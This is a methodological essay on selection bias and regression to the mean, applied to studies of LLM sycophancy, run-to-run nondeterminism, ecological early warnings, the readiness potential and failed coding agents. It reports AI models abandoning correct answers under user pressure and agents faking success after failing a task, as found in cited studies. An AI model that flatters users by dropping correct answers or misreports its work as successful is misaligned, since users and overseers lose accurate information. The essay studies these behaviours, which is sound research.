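Some studies treat initially right and initially wrong answers differently. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) challenges initially right answers without offering new information, and gives relevant evidence when the initial answer was wrong. This separates caving from reasonable updating, but each group still needs its own baseline. In the example above, 69 percent of the wrong answers would turn right without any evidence, and a researcher could easily attribute those corrections to the evidence.

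### Studies that start from correct answers

In *Certainty robustness* (2026), models answered 200 questions and were then asked, "Are you sure?" In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small models trivia questions and then pushed back in four styles, including claimed expertise and an emotional appeal. The table compares both studies' results with the worked example. The two small models' initial accuracy comes from a screening round.

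| Model | Right at first | Right answers that turned wrong | Wrong answers that turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no pressure | 80% | 17% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.6% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.0% | 43.1% | 14.0% |

Redraws leave expected accuracy unchanged, so they should turn right answers wrong about as often as they turn wrong answers right. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones, a difference that redraws could not plausibly produce. Llama 4 Scout corrected 12 wrong answers and abandoned 6 right ones. If both directions were equally likely, 18 changes would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, so Llama 4 Scout's small gain in accuracy may be chance. *Certainty robustness* attributes the gain to a loose attachment to initial answers, but GPT-5.2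 moved between right and wrong 78 times, compared with Llama 4 Scout's 18, and lost accuracy.

Comparing the number of answers that pushback makes wrong with the number it corrects works only on a representative set of questions. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the questions each model got right in screening and added just 30 it got wrong, so raw counts would exaggerate the harm. Weighting their rates by screening accuracy corrects for this. With that weighting, Qwen loses about 20 points of accuracy from pushback and gains about 7, while Llama loses 24 and gains 6. These results still support their conclusion that pushback does these models more harm than good.

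Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of the correct answers flipped, depending on the model. They argue that selection does not explain the high rates. They challenged Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 97.3 percent rate, only on questions it had answered correctly, so in their view the figure understates its instability.

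That argument is about which questions enter the test, but regression comes from lucky answers to those questions. The formula gives a better defense, at least for the high rates. Llama-3.1-8B answered at least 59 percent of the questions correctly, so independent redraws could flip at most 41 percent of its right answers. For Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model, the same reasoning gives a limit of 17 percent, close to its observed 17.5 percent. These limits are probably far too high, because Nikeghbal and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so asking the same question twice should nearly always give the same answer. But the second question came after extra text, and a model that was right only because of the exact wording might change its answer after any added text. A neutral follow-up would have measured how often this happens.

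Their comparison between versions of the challenge doesn't have this weakness. The flip rate rose by 7.1 percentage points on average when they told the models that the opposing argument was their own earlier reasoning, and from 64.3 to 83.0 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. Both versions used the same initially right answers, so any regression affected both and largely cancels in the difference.

Some flips happen too often for regression to the mean to explain. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured the probability that a model gave its first answer, then inserted a wrong answer into the text without attributing it to anyone. When the initial probability was above 99 percent, between 52 and 70 percent of right answers flipped, whereas redrawing them without the insertion would have changed fewer than 1 percent.

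### How much changes when nothing changes

A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0. A server processes many requests together, and the size and makeup of the batch can alter the last digit of a calculation. Occasionally that changes a word, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran 3,380 math, knowledge and coding problems through one small model at temperature 0 and repeated the run under identical settings. Restarting the software changed 1.38 percent of the grades from right to wrong or the reverse. Sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.72 percent. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 86 percent throughout.

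These rates are much smaller than the flip rates in sycophancy studies, but selecting only failures raises them. If the 1.72 percent splits evenly between the two directions, about 1 percent of right answers turn wrong and about 6 percent of wrong answers turn right. A team that reran only the failures would see about 6 percent of them recover because the requests arrived in a different order.

The changes are also concentrated in problems where the model only narrowly preferred its chosen words over the alternatives. When Rane ranked the problems by this margin, the narrowest tenth held about 70 percent of the flips in his comparisons of supposedly harmless server settings. A single rerun gives a poor estimate of the noise, since pairs of restarts differed on anywhere from 25 to 62 problems. When he switched to computing routines whose results don't depend on the batch, restarts and reorderings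 reproduced every text exactly, but storing some of the model's intermediate values at lower precision still changed 3.91 percent of grades.

Where such routines are unavailable, researchers can repeat each condition. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) studies how answers change when the documents behind a question-answering system change. In one of its analyses, a flip counts only if the two runs under each condition agree and neither answer from one condition matches either answer from the other. This rule excludes most random flips. It also excludes questions the model answers inconsistently, which is a serious loss if those are the questions where people can most easily change its answers.

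### Deleting the line of pressure

A more informative approach is to keep the unsettled questions and measure how often models change their answers to them without pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) did this for eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using a procedure called SycoLens that produced 762,018 replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer already in the transcript, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. A matched control deletes only the user's line. The effect of a line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

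Most of the questions ask whether the narrator of a short story acted wrongly or acceptably. Huang and Zhang had each model judge 240 stories 21 times each, which showed how settled its view was. They then usually put an answer matching the model's majority verdict into the transcript and tested nine lines that challenged it. Some lines state the opposite verdict, such as "I'm certain this was wrong". Others only dispute the answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right".

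Opposing opinions and disputes swayed different models. GPT-5 mini flipped 38.1 points more often than its control after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more after a mild dispute. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between an opinion line and a dispute line was −0.01, compared with more than 0.8 between lines of the same kind. Huang and Zhang chose their main tests after a first look at the data, which weakens those tests somewhat, but a later round with 80 new stories and reworded lines found the same pattern. Opus 5 showed no effect from the confident opinion or the mild dispute at any level of uncertainty, and GPT-6 Astra flipped only twice in 24,000 replays of its first committed answers.

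Pressure had much larger effects near a model's own boundary, where its repeated judgments split evenly. The opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on stories where at least 4 of the 21 judgments dissented than on stories where all 21 agreed. Ordinary regression does not explain this gap, because the control had already removed the flips that happen without pressure. However, the gap could arise if pressure multiplied the odds of the opposing answer by the same amount on every story. If it multiplied them by about 7, a 50 percent chance of that answer would rise to 88 percent, while a 1 percent chance would rise to only 7 percent.

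A model can therefore look resistant because its answer started with a bigger lead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by sorting questions into five groups by the initial lead of the model's answer and comparing suggestions within each group. Settled questions still matter in total because there are so many of them. In SycoLens, they accounted for about half the overall effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

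Regression is clearest when the transcript contains an answer the model gives only occasionally. After seeing the opposing opinion, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer between 32.5 and 76.8 points more often than in the control, and the particular line of pressure made little difference. Huang and Zhang conclude that flips from such answers mostly measure regression toward the model's own distribution of answers rather than deference to the user.

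This also shows a limit of the control. Without a user's line, the model tends to keep the unusual answer. Any challenge seems to weaken this tendency, and the model returns to the answer it would normally give. Subtracting the control leaves this delayed regression in the result. The content of the line still matters, since a line that agreed with the unusual answer reduced flips in eight of the ten models.

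### Why independent redraws overcorrect

Huang and Zhang found that subtracting the flips that independent redraws would produce, such as the 17 percent in the earlier example, usually overcorrects for regression when the first answer stays in the conversation. On stories where a model sometimes gave a minority answer, a fresh draw would return to the majority side 79 percent of the time. When the transcript contained the model's own minority answer and the user applied no pressure, the model returned only about 33 percent of the time. That rose to about 42 percent when the answer was a verdict with no reasoning.

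The difference was even larger on arithmetic problems that required tracking a number through many steps. Without pressure, Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1 percent of their answers on the longest problems each was given, although fresh draws would have disagreed 27 to 41 percent of the time.

Suppose a team observes a 20 percent flip rate in the earlier example. Subtracting the 17 percent redraw rate would attribute 3 percentage points to the pushback. If the deleted-line control flips 5 percent of the time, subtracting that rate instead would attribute 15 points to the pushback. The redraw rate is the right baseline when each question starts a new session, and the deleted-line control is the right one when the answer remains in view. Omitting the control would also be a mistake, because Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its arithmetic answers without any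 pressure. In the same problems, its minority answers flipped 27.4 percentage points more often than its majority answers.

The arithmetic problems have known solutions, so Huang and Zhang could also test whether pressure moves models toward the truth. A wrong answer is often not the model's usual one, so a model that merely returned to its usual answer could seem to be correcting itself. To remove this effect, they gave equal weight to problems the model usually gets right and problems it usually gets wrong. Regression moves answers toward the truth on the first group and away from it on the second, so the effects cancel if, as they assumed, regression is equally strong in both.

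After this adjustment, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones when shown an opposing opinion, and it often reworked the problem in writing before changing its answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any new work. A single flip rate would have hidden this difference.

### How the choice of axis bends a curve

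Researchers often plot change against starting value. Regression to the mean can bias the slope of such a plot even when they discard no data, because sorting cases by starting value is also a form of selection.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions to see how far each hint raised the chance of the suggested answer. They tested three small models on 800 questions each, sampling every question 200 or 500 times with and without the hint. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at a probability of 50 percent and about 2.2 at 90 percent. The average change was roughly the same whether the suggested answer had started at 10 percent or 90 percent. In the Qwen model, a dog's opinion raised the log-odds by about 2.4 and a professor's by about 3.9.

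To study where such a pattern might come from, they trained a small model on an artificial task and rewarded it for following hints. The training also changed the model's answers to questions without hints. Let X be the log-odds of the suggested answer without a hint before training, and let C be the change from training, so that the log-odds without a hint after training are Y = X + C. If the log-odds with the hint after training are X + k, where k is constant, then the hint's effect after training is (X + k) − Y = k − C.

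Plotted against X, the average effect is flat at k, provided that C averages zero and is unrelated to X. Plotted against Y, it declines. A question with a high Y is more likely to be one that training happened to push upward, and the effect subtracts that same push. If X and C are normally distributed with variances σ_X² and σ_C², and X has mean μ, then the average effect at Y = y is

k − (y − μ) × σ_C²/(σ_X² + σ_C²)

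For instance, let k be 1.67, μ be 0, and the standard deviations of X and C be 2 and 1. The average effect is 2.11 for answers that start at 10 percent after training, 1.67 for those at 50 percent, and 1.23 for those at 90 percent. The questions and the model are the same as in the flat plot, and only the horizontal axis has changed, but a reader would naturally infer that hints work less well on answers the model already favors.

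Sampling noise creates the same slope when researchers use one estimate both as the starting value and as the baseline they subtract. A lucky run of answers without the hint moves a question to the right on the plot and shrinks its measured effect. Guo and colleagues avoided this by splitting the answers without hints in half. They used one half for the horizontal axis and the other for the subtraction, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

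Even after the samples are split, the curve bends down near 100 percent, because a model that gives the suggested answer in all 500 samples can't have a higher measured log-odds. A simulation with a constant average effect showed the same bend. But some slopes remain after the split. For example, when a professor said the answer was not X, the Gemma model moved away from X more strongly if X had started out likely.

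*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar slope when comparing successive versions of Llama and Qwen models. The newer version tended to do better on questions the older one usually got wrong, and worse on questions the older one usually got right. The paper argues that regression explains only part of this, because regression doesn't depend on subject, yet Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law. But random noise would also lower scores in different subjects for different families, so the argument needs an estimate of how much each subject's score changes when the same version takes the test twice.

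## Build-ups found by looking backwards from an event

The filters described so far select whole runs, but researchers can also select moments within runs. In event alignment, they find each point where an event such as a harmful reply or a crash occurred, line up the records so that the event falls at time zero, and average the records at each time before it. If the average rises toward time zero, the rise can be mistaken for a precursor, something that began before the event and led to it.

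When the event is a fluctuating signal reaching a high level, a rise beforehand is bound to appear. Suppose a team records conversations of several hundred turns, in which harm scores are roughly normal with a constant average of 3, a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring turns. The team picks out every turn that scored 7. As in the filtered runs with the same correlation, the excess over the average halves with each step back, so the score averages 5 one turn before a 7, 4 two turns before and 3.5 three turns before. Harm seems to build up over several turns before reaching 7, even though the average across all turns stays constant.

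The team may not have discarded any conversations, since any long enough conversation will eventually reach 7. It selects on the outcome by using the event to set time zero, which is easier to miss than filtering conversations by outcome. (Doob's h-transform describes both kinds of selection.) Checking the turns after the event would help, because in this example the average falls after the event just as it rose before it. But a team that stops each conversation at the first 7 never sees the fall. Using only the first 7 also lowers the earlier averages somewhat, because all the earlier scores must be below 7.

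The build-up has some predictive value. The chance that the next turn scores 7 or more is about 4 percent after a turn that scores 5, compared with 1 percent after a turn that scores 3. Still, an alarm set to go off at 5 would be wrong about 24 times in 25, even though the aligned plot shows a score of 5 just before the event.

### Populations that collapsed by chance

Ecologists want to know when a lake or a fish stock is about to tip into a different state. In theory, a system near such a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Autocorrelation then rises because the system's state more closely resembles its recent past, and variance rises because the effects of disturbances accumulate. Researchers have tested these warning signals mostly on systems they already knew had collapsed or were about to.

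Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions, so the tipping point never came closer, but the population collapsed by chance in 266 cases. The "warning signs" in those records were upward trends in variance and autocorrelation, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. An ecologist who had only those records could easily have concluded that conditions were getting worse.

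The reason is much the same as in the conversations. To collapse by chance, a population must first drift far from its usual level. A large excursion near the end of a record raises the variance there, and a long one raises the autocorrelation. Cutting the record later also makes the warning look stronger, because it includes more of the final fall.

This shifts the distribution of tau without making every record rise. In an earlier pilot, described in Boettiger's notebook entry *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (2012), 129 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. Tau ranged from −1 to 1 among both the collapsed runs and the survivors, so the tau of a single record was little help in telling the two groups apart.

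Boettiger and Hastings call the mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom argument that the accused is probably guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if they were innocent. In ecology, it means confusing the chance of a signal given a collapse with the chance of a collapse given the signal. How much the two differ depends on how common collapses are, which is unclear in their manuscript because it gives the number of simulated populations as both 20,000 and 1,000. The collapse rate would be 1.3 percent with the first number and 26.6 percent with the second.

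The collapsed records show these trends at either collapse rate, but an alarm based on them would be much less useful at the lower rate. Suppose variance rises in 80 percent of the populations that collapse and 40 percent of those that survive. Of the populations with rising variance, 2.6 percent would go on to collapse at the lower rate and 42 percent at the higher rate. False alarms also occur in financial markets. According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, variability rose before every known crash, but it also rose strongly on seven other occasions when no crash followed.

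Boettiger and Hastings also tried a model-based test from their paper *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). The test fits two models to a record: an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with a constant pull toward the resting level, and a model in which the pull weakens steadily as a tipping point approaches. It then simulates 500 records from each fitted model to see how often chance alone would favor the wrong one. A population that collapses by chance makes a large excursion without any weakening of the pull, so this test is less likely to give a false warning than one based on a trend in variance. In the pilot, it detected no warning in the runs that crashed. The published study found that the bias affected this test less but did not disappear, presumably because a long excursion can resemble a weakening pull in a short record.

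The usual significance test for tau is flawed even without selection. It assumes independent data points, but researchers calculate variance and autocorrelation in overlapping windows, so neighboring values are similar. With enough data, the trend will test as significant whether or not there is a warning signal.

*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up to the simulation study, argues that collapses driven by chance alone must be fast compared with the system's usual dynamics. Even if a signal on the way to such a collapse counts as a real warning, because the population is already in danger, the warning must be just as fast, and so must the response to it.

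### An alarm that went off in every hive

Testing whether a signal predicts collapse requires records from systems that did not collapse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten beehives in northern Italy in 2018. Treatment defined the two groups. The five treated hives survived, while the other five, which had heavy mite infestations, eventually collapsed.

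Unlike the simulated population, the infested colonies had a real and worsening problem. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in these colonies, as the theory predicts, but healthy hives showed similar trends. Proverbio and colleagues compared the groups using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an indicator ranks a collapsing hive above a surviving one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 in daily averages and 0.53 in the 20-minute data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A simple fall in mean temperature scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66.

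With five hives in each group, the standard error of a useless indicator's AUC is about 0.19, so all these scores are compatible with either no predictive value or a modest amount. Proverbio and colleagues set the alarm threshold for the fall in mean temperature at the level that best separated the groups. In the daily data, the alarm missed two of the five doomed hives and went off in all five healthy ones. In the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten, with a median date of September 20 in the doomed hives and September 23 in the healthy ones.

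Their simulations suggest that a real signal may be of little use because detecting it can take much longer than a beekeeper can wait. In a standard model of a colony heading for collapse, a year of data produced no lasting significant trend at any sampling rate. With frequent measurements over 10,000 days, the trends became detectable after about 1,600 days.

### The seconds before a finger moves

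When people press a button at a time of their own choosing, scalp electrodes record a slow negative drift in voltage that begins about two seconds before the press. Researchers usually see this drift, called the readiness potential, by aligning many trials at the press and averaging the signal that came before it. Since its discovery in the 1960s, they have often interpreted its onset as the start of preparation or as an unconscious decision to move.

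People report the urge to move much later, on average 142 milliseconds before the press in the data that Schurger (2018) reanalyzed in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*. On the classic reading, the brain has therefore decided well before the person is aware of the decision, which is why the signal is prominent in debates about free will.

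In 2012 Schurger and his colleagues proposed that the average itself creates much of the build-up. In their model, the stochastic accumulator, a signal x fluctuates and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over a short time Δt, x changes by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

where I is a constant push toward moving, k is the rate at which x leaks away, ξ is a random number and c sets the size of the noise. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process again, with a threshold added. In the fitted model, I is 0.11, k is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The push alone would bring x to I/k, or 0.22, and the threshold is 0.298, so noise has to supply the rest.

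Simulated trials rise and fall, but averaging them after aligning them at the crossing gives a smooth ramp like the readiness potential. The start of the ramp does not mark any event in the individual trials. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, under this account, the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge to move.

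The model also predicts that when people move in response to an unexpected sound, rather than choosing when to move, they should respond fastest if the constantly fluctuating signal happens to be near the threshold already. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that a second experiment confirmed this. A slow negative drift came before the fast responses, although the participants could not have known when the sound would come.

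Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, used random interruptions to study what people knew about their own preparation to move. They told 24 participants to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but not to press it if they heard a tone. After the tone, the participants said whether they had been preparing to move. If the readiness potential marks a conscious intention, it should appear before the tone in trials where people answered yes and be absent where they answered no.

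The brain signals before the tone did not differ between the two answers, and the data favored no difference by about 11 to 1. A clear build-up appeared in trials where the participant pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone, when it was too late to stop the movement. When Gavenas and colleagues mixed those trials with the yes answers, the combined trials also showed a build-up. An earlier study found readiness potentials only before yes answers, and a few movements already under way could have produced that result.

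Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several models. In their version of the classic account, people say yes if the unconscious decision has already happened, which predicts a difference that does not appear in the data. The stochastic accumulator also failed to match the data when answers depended on the level of x at the tone. It matched only when answers depended on whether x kept rising during the 200 milliseconds after the tone. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since they tried two reporting rules for the accumulator and one for the classic model.

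In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that the evidence for noise playing the leading part is only indirect, and that the constant push is the larger input to the accumulator. In their simulation of the 2012 model, 52.7 percent of trials crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the push was still driving the average up. A steady build-up whose speed varies from trial to trial can also fit the data.

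They also ran the model with no push and a lower threshold. This version no longer matched how long people wait before moving, but it still produced a typical readiness potential. So we can't tell from the shape of the average how much of the build-up is noise.

The spread of the trials may help, but aligning them to the event affects the spread too. In the accumulator model, every trial is at the threshold at time zero, so the trials converge on it whatever drives them. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, therefore compared actions that people timed themselves with the same actions done on instruction, and found that the spread shrank more before the self-timed ones. An accumulator could reproduce this only if its noise also decreased before the movement, which suggests that something does change in advance.

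Researchers also select which participants contribute to these averages. Schurger left out two of 16 participants because they showed no readiness potential, and Gavenas and colleagues left out four of 24. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of the signal's shape, but the resulting averages exaggerate how reliably the signal comes before a movement.

### Reading failed agents from the end

Studies of failed AI agents often work backwards too, but instead of taking an average, a reader who knows that a run failed goes back through it to find where it went wrong. In *Failure as a Process* (July 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues did this for agents that work through a computer's command line. They combined seven models with three scaffolds, the software that lets a model issue commands and read the results.

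From 3,843 completed runs, Zhao and colleagues kept those on the 89 tasks that had runs from all the combinations, except for 75 runs that were unavailable. This left 1,184 failures and 610 successes. A model drafted the labels, and two people checked every failed run. The labels marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered (which the study calls lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median steps for these were 7, about 12 and about 16 respectively, and the median length of a failed run was 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the outcome of many failed runs is settled early.

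However, the labels depend on what happened later. An error counts as decisive because the run failed, and a run counts as past lock-in because it didn't recover. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they label errors in hindsight, and that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery. If an agent makes a mistake at step 7 and would recover from it half the time, the failed runs will still show a decisive error at step 7.

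The study did look for errors in the successful runs and found that 71 percent of them, about 433 runs, had recovered from at least one. Adding the 1,184 failures gives about 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27 percent succeeded, compared with 34 percent of all runs. The comparison is rough, because the errors in successful runs may have been milder, but it suggests that an error at an early step is far from certain to make the run fail.

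The analysis of causes has no such counterpart. In 30.7 percent of the failures, the decisive error was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents check critical assumptions. That may be good advice, but agents in successful runs may also act on unchecked assumptions that happen to be true. The case for more checking depends on how often an unchecked assumption leads to failure, which the 30.7 percent figure does not measure.

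Hindsight also biases one of the comparisons with successful runs. Before recovery became impossible, 92 percent of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37 percent of failed ones. The agent has the whole of a successful run to respond, because recovery never becomes impossible. In a failed run, the count stops once recovery is impossible, which happens a median of one step after the decisive error and usually before any visible sign. This difference in time must explain some of the gap.

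A similar problem affects the finding that agents fake success in response to failure, rather than failing because they fake success. This finding rests on 84 percent of fabrication having begun at or after lock-in. But lock-in is defined as the point after which no fix came, and an agent that starts to fabricate results has usually stopped trying to fix the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect lock-in without knowing how a run ended. They gave it the opening portions of 300 failed and 300 successful runs and had it classify whether each was already past lock-in. Its positive classifications were correct 82 percent of the time, though that figure would be lower for agents that seldom fail. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8 percent of the cases. Its median lead time was zero, and it flagged at most 8.7 percent of failures before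 lock-in. Without knowing the outcome, the model missed most of the early, decisive errors that are noticeable in hindsight.

### Correct code that the agent later spoiled

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, describe a more specific failure, in which a coding agent writes nearly correct code and then ruins it. They classified 914 failed runs by seven models, all on one scaffold, from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with reference fixes and tests. In each run, the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the reference fix changes, but its final code was still wrong. They classified 97 of these runs (10.6 percent) as cases where the agent wrote nearly correct code and later overwrote or corrupted it.

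The rule for this category checks how much an edit overlaps with the reference fix, but doesn't separately check whether a later edit made the code worse. A failed run can therefore qualify just because its best edit was about half right. A closer comparison of the 97 runs found that five reproduced the reference fix exactly, 25 came near it, and 66 matched it only in part.

The five exact cases are solid evidence that agents can solve a problem and then lose the solution. Kim and colleagues ran the intermediate code from these cases through the benchmark's tests, and it passed all of them.

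The classification leaves out runs that reached the right code and succeeded, so it cannot show how often agents lose the right code after reaching it. The pass rates that Kim and colleagues report for the seven models imply 1,566 successful runs, all of which ended with working code. Five other runs are known to have had a working fix and lost it, which is 0.3 percent of the 1,571 runs known to have had one. Counting the 25 near matches as lost working fixes too would raise this to 1.9 percent. The true rate could be higher, because an agent may also write and lose a working fix that looks nothing like the reference.

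The successful runs also matter for the remedy. Kim and colleagues propose a checkpoint that freezes any edit that passes the tests. It would have saved all five exact cases, and it should do little harm elsewhere if the tests are good. Without reliable tests, a checkpoint would have to freeze code that only looks nearly correct. Many successful runs probably pass through such code before reaching a working fix, and the checkpoint would stop them there.

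## Collider bias and task difficulty when runs are sorted by success

A study of failures needs successful runs for comparison, but adding them does not remove every bias. Sorting runs by success also selects on the outcome. It can create a correlation between two unrelated causes of failure, and it can make a behavior look damaging when a hard task caused both the behavior and the failure.

### Two causes that look like substitutes

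Suppose a team has 1,000 conversations with several versions of a chatbot. In 30 percent of them the user puts pressure on the chatbot, and in 30 percent the version has weak safeguards. Users don't know which version they have, so pressure and weak safeguards are independent. Either one produces a harmful ending, and nothing else does.

| | Lax version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| User applies pressure | 90 (harmful) | 210 (harmful) |
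| No pressure | 210 (harmful) | 490 (harmless) |

The team keeps the 510 harmful conversations. Users apply pressure in 90 of the 300 with a lax version (30 percent) and in all 210 with a strict version. The correlation between pressure and laxity is zero in the full set and −0.7 in the kept set. A reader of the kept conversations might conclude that users press strict chatbots more often than lax ones, although users treated both the same way.

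The 30 percent figure is accurate. Every conversation with a lax version ended in harm, so the filter dropped none of them. All the distortion comes from the strict versions, where the filter dropped the 490 conversations without pressure.

The same reasoning is sound for a single conversation. Someone who knows only that it ended in harm should put the chance of pressure at 59 percent (300 of 510), then lower it to 30 percent on learning that the version was lax. This is called explaining away. When an effect has occurred, evidence for one cause reduces belief in the other. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that people do this only weakly and that most language models do it more strongly. The mistake is to treat the inference as a fact about how users behave.

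Causes in real conversations rarely guarantee harm, and the way they combine determines what the filter does. Let h₁₁ be the chance of harm with both causes present, h₀₀ the chance with neither, and h₁₀ and h₀₁ the chances with only one. The filter multiplies the odds ratio between the causes, which is 1 when they are independent, by

(h₁₁ × h₀₀)/(h₁₀ × h₀₁)

In the example h₀₀ is zero, so the odds ratio falls to zero. Suppose instead that harm follows 2 percent of the time with neither cause, 10 percent with one and 50 percent with both. The factor is then exactly 1, and pressure is present in 68 percent of the harmful conversations whether the version is lax or strict. The association appears among the harmless conversations, where pressure is present in 19 percent of those with a lax version and 28 percent of those with a strict one. If both causes together produced harm 80 percent of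 the time, pressure would be present in 77 percent of the harmful conversations with a lax version and 68 percent of those with a strict one, so pressure and laxity would appear positively associated. The team can't tell from the harmful conversations alone which of these situations it is in.

### Difficulty as a common cause

Confounding can make comparisons equally misleading without any filter. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 40 on a hard one, and it solves 90 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones. The solved runs average 25 steps and the failed runs 37.5. Failed runs are 50 percent longer on average, even though successful and failed runs are the same length at each difficulty level.

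Here difficulty affects both the length and the result. Length and result are associated in the complete data, and comparing runs on equally difficult tasks removes the association. Pressure and laxity, by contrast, are unrelated in the complete data and become related only when the team looks at runs with the same outcome. A table of correlations doesn't show which variable is a confounder and which is a collider, so the team has to know, or assume, what affects what.

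### What a correctness filter adds to a score

Collider bias and task difficulty can both be problems in tests of faithfulness (whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer) that count only correct answers. Pan and Pan measured the effect of that filter on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A program can recompute the right answer after any change, so they could score every problem, including those the model got wrong.

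The model received each problem in two separate requests, once in its original form and once with one intermediate result replaced by a new value. C is 1 if the model answered the original correctly and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the model gave the answer that follows from the new value, which the paper calls compliance, and 0 otherwise. The unfiltered faithfulness score is the average of A over all problems, and the filtered score is the average of A over problems with C = 1.

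The difference between the two scores follows from the definition of covariance. The filtered score is E[AC]/P(C=1), because AC is 1 only when the model both complied and was correct. Subtracting the unfiltered score gives

gap = E[AC]/P(C=1) − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C=1))/P(C=1) = Cov(A, C)/P(C=1)

This is an identity, so it holds whatever the causes of A and C. It also covers two results from simpler cases. If A is the next value of a run's chance of passing and C records whether the run passes, the gap is the rise in that chance among kept runs, Var(pₜ₊₁)/pₜ. And when a model answers questions twice without pressure, its second-attempt accuracy on the questions it first got right exceeds its overall accuracy by the covariance between the two attempts divided by the overall accuracy.

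The main run tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems. The model was correct and complied on 299, was correct but did not comply on 216, complied but was wrong on the original on 208, and did neither on 277. The unfiltered score, which counts compliance on all problems, is 507 out of 1,000, or 50.7 percent. The filtered score, which counts only problems the model got right, is 299 out of 515, or 58.1 percent, which is 7.4 percentage points higher.

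| Model | Problems | Accuracy | All problems | Correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| glm-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

All four gaps are positive, but two of the intervals include zero. When the models are pooled and comparisons are made only within each model, the odds of compliance are 1.70 times as high on problems the model had answered correctly as on the others. The result is weaker without GLM-5.3 but remains statistically significant (p = 0.025). Two further models answered every original correctly, so the filter dropped nothing and the identity guarantees a gap of zero.

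This filter kept about half the problems and produced a gap of 7.4 points. For a given correlation between A and C, a stricter filter produces a larger gap, in proportion to √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share kept. The correlation for GLM-5.3 was only 0.15, but at that correlation a filter that kept 5.7 percent of cases, like the one on the low-start conversations earlier, would raise the score by 31 points.

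The experiment is better evidence about filtering than about faithfulness. Because the edited problem is a separate request, A measures whether the model can solve a second, closely related problem, not whether changing the model's own reasoning would change its answer. A model that is good at a certain kind of arithmetic will tend to do well on both problems, whether or not its written steps determine its answers. The edit also supplies a value that the model would otherwise have to compute, which may be why GLM-5.3 complied on 55 percent of the longest problems but solved only 30 percent of the originals.

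### How much of the gap comes from difficulty

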